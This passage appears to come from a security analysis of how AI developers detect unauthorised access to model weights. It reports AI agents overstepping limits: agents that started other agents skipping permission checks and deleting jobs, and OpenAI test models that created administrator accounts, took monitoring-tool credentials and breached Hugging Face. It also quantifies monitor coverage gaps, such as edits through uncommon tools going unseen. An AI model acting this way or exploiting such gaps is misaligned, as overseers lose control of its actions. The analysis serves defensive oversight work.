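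### Legal duties in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Its chapter on safety and security comes close to requiring developers to monitor access to model weights. Signatories set a security goal that covers insider threats. For unreleased models, they monitor access on the devices that store the weights, with alerts if someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device, and at least every six months they audit who has access. They may instead use other measures that achieve the same goal.

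Auditing every six months is a minimum, and it is far too infrequent to be the only check. If Keller added the third role at a random time, a twice-yearly audit would find it after three months on average.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer, including by people inside the company. The law lets developers choose their methods and sets no interval for checking permissions.

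The California law also requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, but unauthorised access to weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The third role would not meet that test, and neither would most thefts when they happen. In June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed a broader rule that would make any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights a critical safety incident. Even this rule would depend on the developer's own detection, because a company can report only a theft it has noticed.

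### How Anthropic watches its AI agents

Anthropic has published more evidence about monitoring AI agents than about monitoring administrators. The evidence about agents is relevant to permissions because an agent using Keller's credentials could add the third role itself.

In February, a language model checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced for more than 90% of employees. In a test, it flagged 91% of 187 artificial records of subtle attacks. In ordinary use, it raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model filtered out common false alarms, a summarising tool condensed the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full records each week.

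Anthropic tested the first model but not the filter, which could discard some of the attacks that the model flagged, just as tfdrift's severity threshold discarded a security change in the earlier test. The share of attacks that would reach a person may therefore be lower than 91%. None of the published results measures how well the system detects a change in who can read the weights.

Claude Code usually asks the employee for approval before running an unfamiliar command. In the same report, Anthropic says this check was weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because almost every command is harmless and employees stop paying attention. This supports the earlier worry that reviewers who see many routine access requests will stop reading them.

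By August, Anthropic had two monitors that examined records of its models' work afterwards, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Their coverage depended on how an employee used the model:

| Internal traffic | Monitor that reads only the model's output | Monitor that also reads the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Common agent tools | All output with extended reasoning | 25% of impactful actions by common coding agents |
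| Other traffic in which the model uses tools | 5% of output with extended reasoning | 0.2% |

If an agent edited the bucket's policy once through a less common tool, both monitors would miss the edit about 95% of the time, assuming the agent used extended reasoning and the monitors sample independently. A monitor for AI agents would also miss an edit that Keller made by hand in the cloud console.

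Anthropic let a staff member of METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks attacking this monitoring system. The tester found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The planted grants described earlier would test alerts about access to weights in the same way.

### What Anthropic found late

Several incidents in the August report involved problems that could also hide an access grant. In one, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company wasn't logging that employee's AI use. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

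Anthropic discovered the unmonitored agents only because of the deletion. The company believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, although monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive clusters. The third role would be harder to discover this way, because copying a file doesn't remove anything a colleague would miss.

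In a longer failure, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the outside contractors who rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, so Anthropic could not take the absence of flags as evidence that there had been no misuse. This was suppression in the sense used earlier, though apparently accidental. Anthropic could still investigate because it had kept the conversations. It searched them with another model and found no evidence of concerning misuse. A developer that loses its drift alerts would similarly need a separate copy of the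 change log to find out what it had missed.

In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that let them use several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and says nobody reached the model weights. The response took less than 1% of the time the contractors had access, so a faster response would have barely reduced the exposure. Detecting the access a week earlier would have cut it roughly in half.

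*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A configuration error in an outside company's test environment had let the models reach the internet, which Anthropic had not intended.

The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic only began reviewing the records about three months later, on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. According to thezvi, events at OpenAI prompted the review, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would have noticed the incidents by itself.

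Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the company had not fully answered which periods and models those runs covered, or whether it could confirm that there were no other incidents. A drift report should also state its coverage, because "no unapproved readers found" means little if nobody knows which accounts the scanner read.

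### Unauthorised accounts at OpenAI

During internal tests in mid-2026, OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to systems at OpenAI and other companies. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident includes a timeline detailed enough to measure how long some unauthorised accounts lasted.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June, 20:28 | A model creates an administrator account in an internal software repository, followed by a second one nine minutes later |
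| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual network activity. On-call staff link it to a test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4 July | The repository stops working after sustained activity by the models |
| 5 July | Staff investigate the outage and find an unauthorised account |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 19 July, 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual identity-related calls |
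| 19 July, 16:48 | A model creates another administrator account |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Staff delete the account created on 19 July |

In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

The first accounts existed for almost nine days before OpenAI opened a security incident. Monitoring was reasonably quick, with an alert on 27 June, about a day after the models created the accounts. The delay came from the people on call, who knew the activity came from a test and apparently took this as a reason not to worry. Someone who received an alert about the third role could make the same mistake after learning that Keller, a trusted administrator, had added it.

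On 19 July, staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, a model created the last account in the table, which lasted eight hours. At 1 gigabit per second, someone could copy the 2 TB model in the running example in less time than either of those periods. By mid-afternoon, the models had also obtained credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Those credentials need as much protection as the systems the tool monitors.

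Information also travelled slowly inside the company. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed models communicating with each other in an unintended way and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still didn't know about these communications or understand their significance. The problem had not surfaced by the definition used earlier, because the people who knew about it couldn't act on it.

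Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, learned of the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI connected it with the tests. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI found evidence that its models were involved on 20 July.

OpenAI's efforts to secure model weights as part of its response exposed a gap in its inventory. By 23 July it had locked down the weights of the model family mainly responsible and reported that all their workloads had been shut down. It later found another version from the same family still in use and shut it down on 29 July. Finding that version took six more days even though OpenAI was searching openly for its own models with the whole company's support. A copy of the weights that an administrator had deliberately hidden could take much longer to find.

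These figures don't show how soon OpenAI would notice a grant like Keller's. The unauthorised accounts were in a software repository and did not by themselves give anyone access to weights. The models that created them also caused an outage, which a careful employee would avoid doing. But the research systems may have been monitored less closely than the storage that holds OpenAI's most valuable weights. The record is better evidence of how staff handle ambiguous alerts than of how many permission changes they detect.

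### OpenAI's new monitoring

OpenAI has announced a common baseline of monitoring across its research systems that will include identity and access management, which controls cloud permissions. It is also adding automated tests that regularly check whether its controls work, and bait that reveals intruders. These measures could help detect an out-of-band grant, but OpenAI gives no target for how soon a permission alert should reach a person.

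OpenAI aims for the monitors that read its models' reasoning and actions to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds.

The rule about pausing would have changed the outcome on 27 June if the alert had counted as severe, because the rule makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. A developer could adopt the same rule for weights and suspend a new reader's access unless someone finds the approval within a few minutes. Half an hour would be too long, because copying the weights over a fast connection takes 27 minutes.

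OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made the estimate after learning exactly what to look for. The monitors also rely on records of a model's reasoning and actions, which don't exist when an administrator edits a bucket's policy by hand. The new baseline for permissions matters more for Keller's grant, but its performance is still unknown.

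### The unreviewed change to Grok

The clearest public case of a change to an AI company's live settings bypassing review involved a chatbot's instructions. In May 2025, users of the social network X noticed that Grok, xAI's chatbot, kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said on 15 May that someone had circumvented its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. It said the change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

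As with the third role, xAI had a process for approving changes, and somebody with enough access changed the live version of Grok's instructions without going through it. xAI promised extra checks to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing the instructions on GitHub.

Outsiders can inspect the declared instructions that xAI publishes on GitHub, but they can't see the live ones. If an employee again changed only the live instructions, the GitHub file would not change. xAI would have to compare the two itself or wait for users to notice strange answers.

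People noticed the change to Grok quickly because it altered what the public saw. Granting new read access to a storage bucket that holds model weights doesn't change the model's answers, so a developer can't count on users to notice it.
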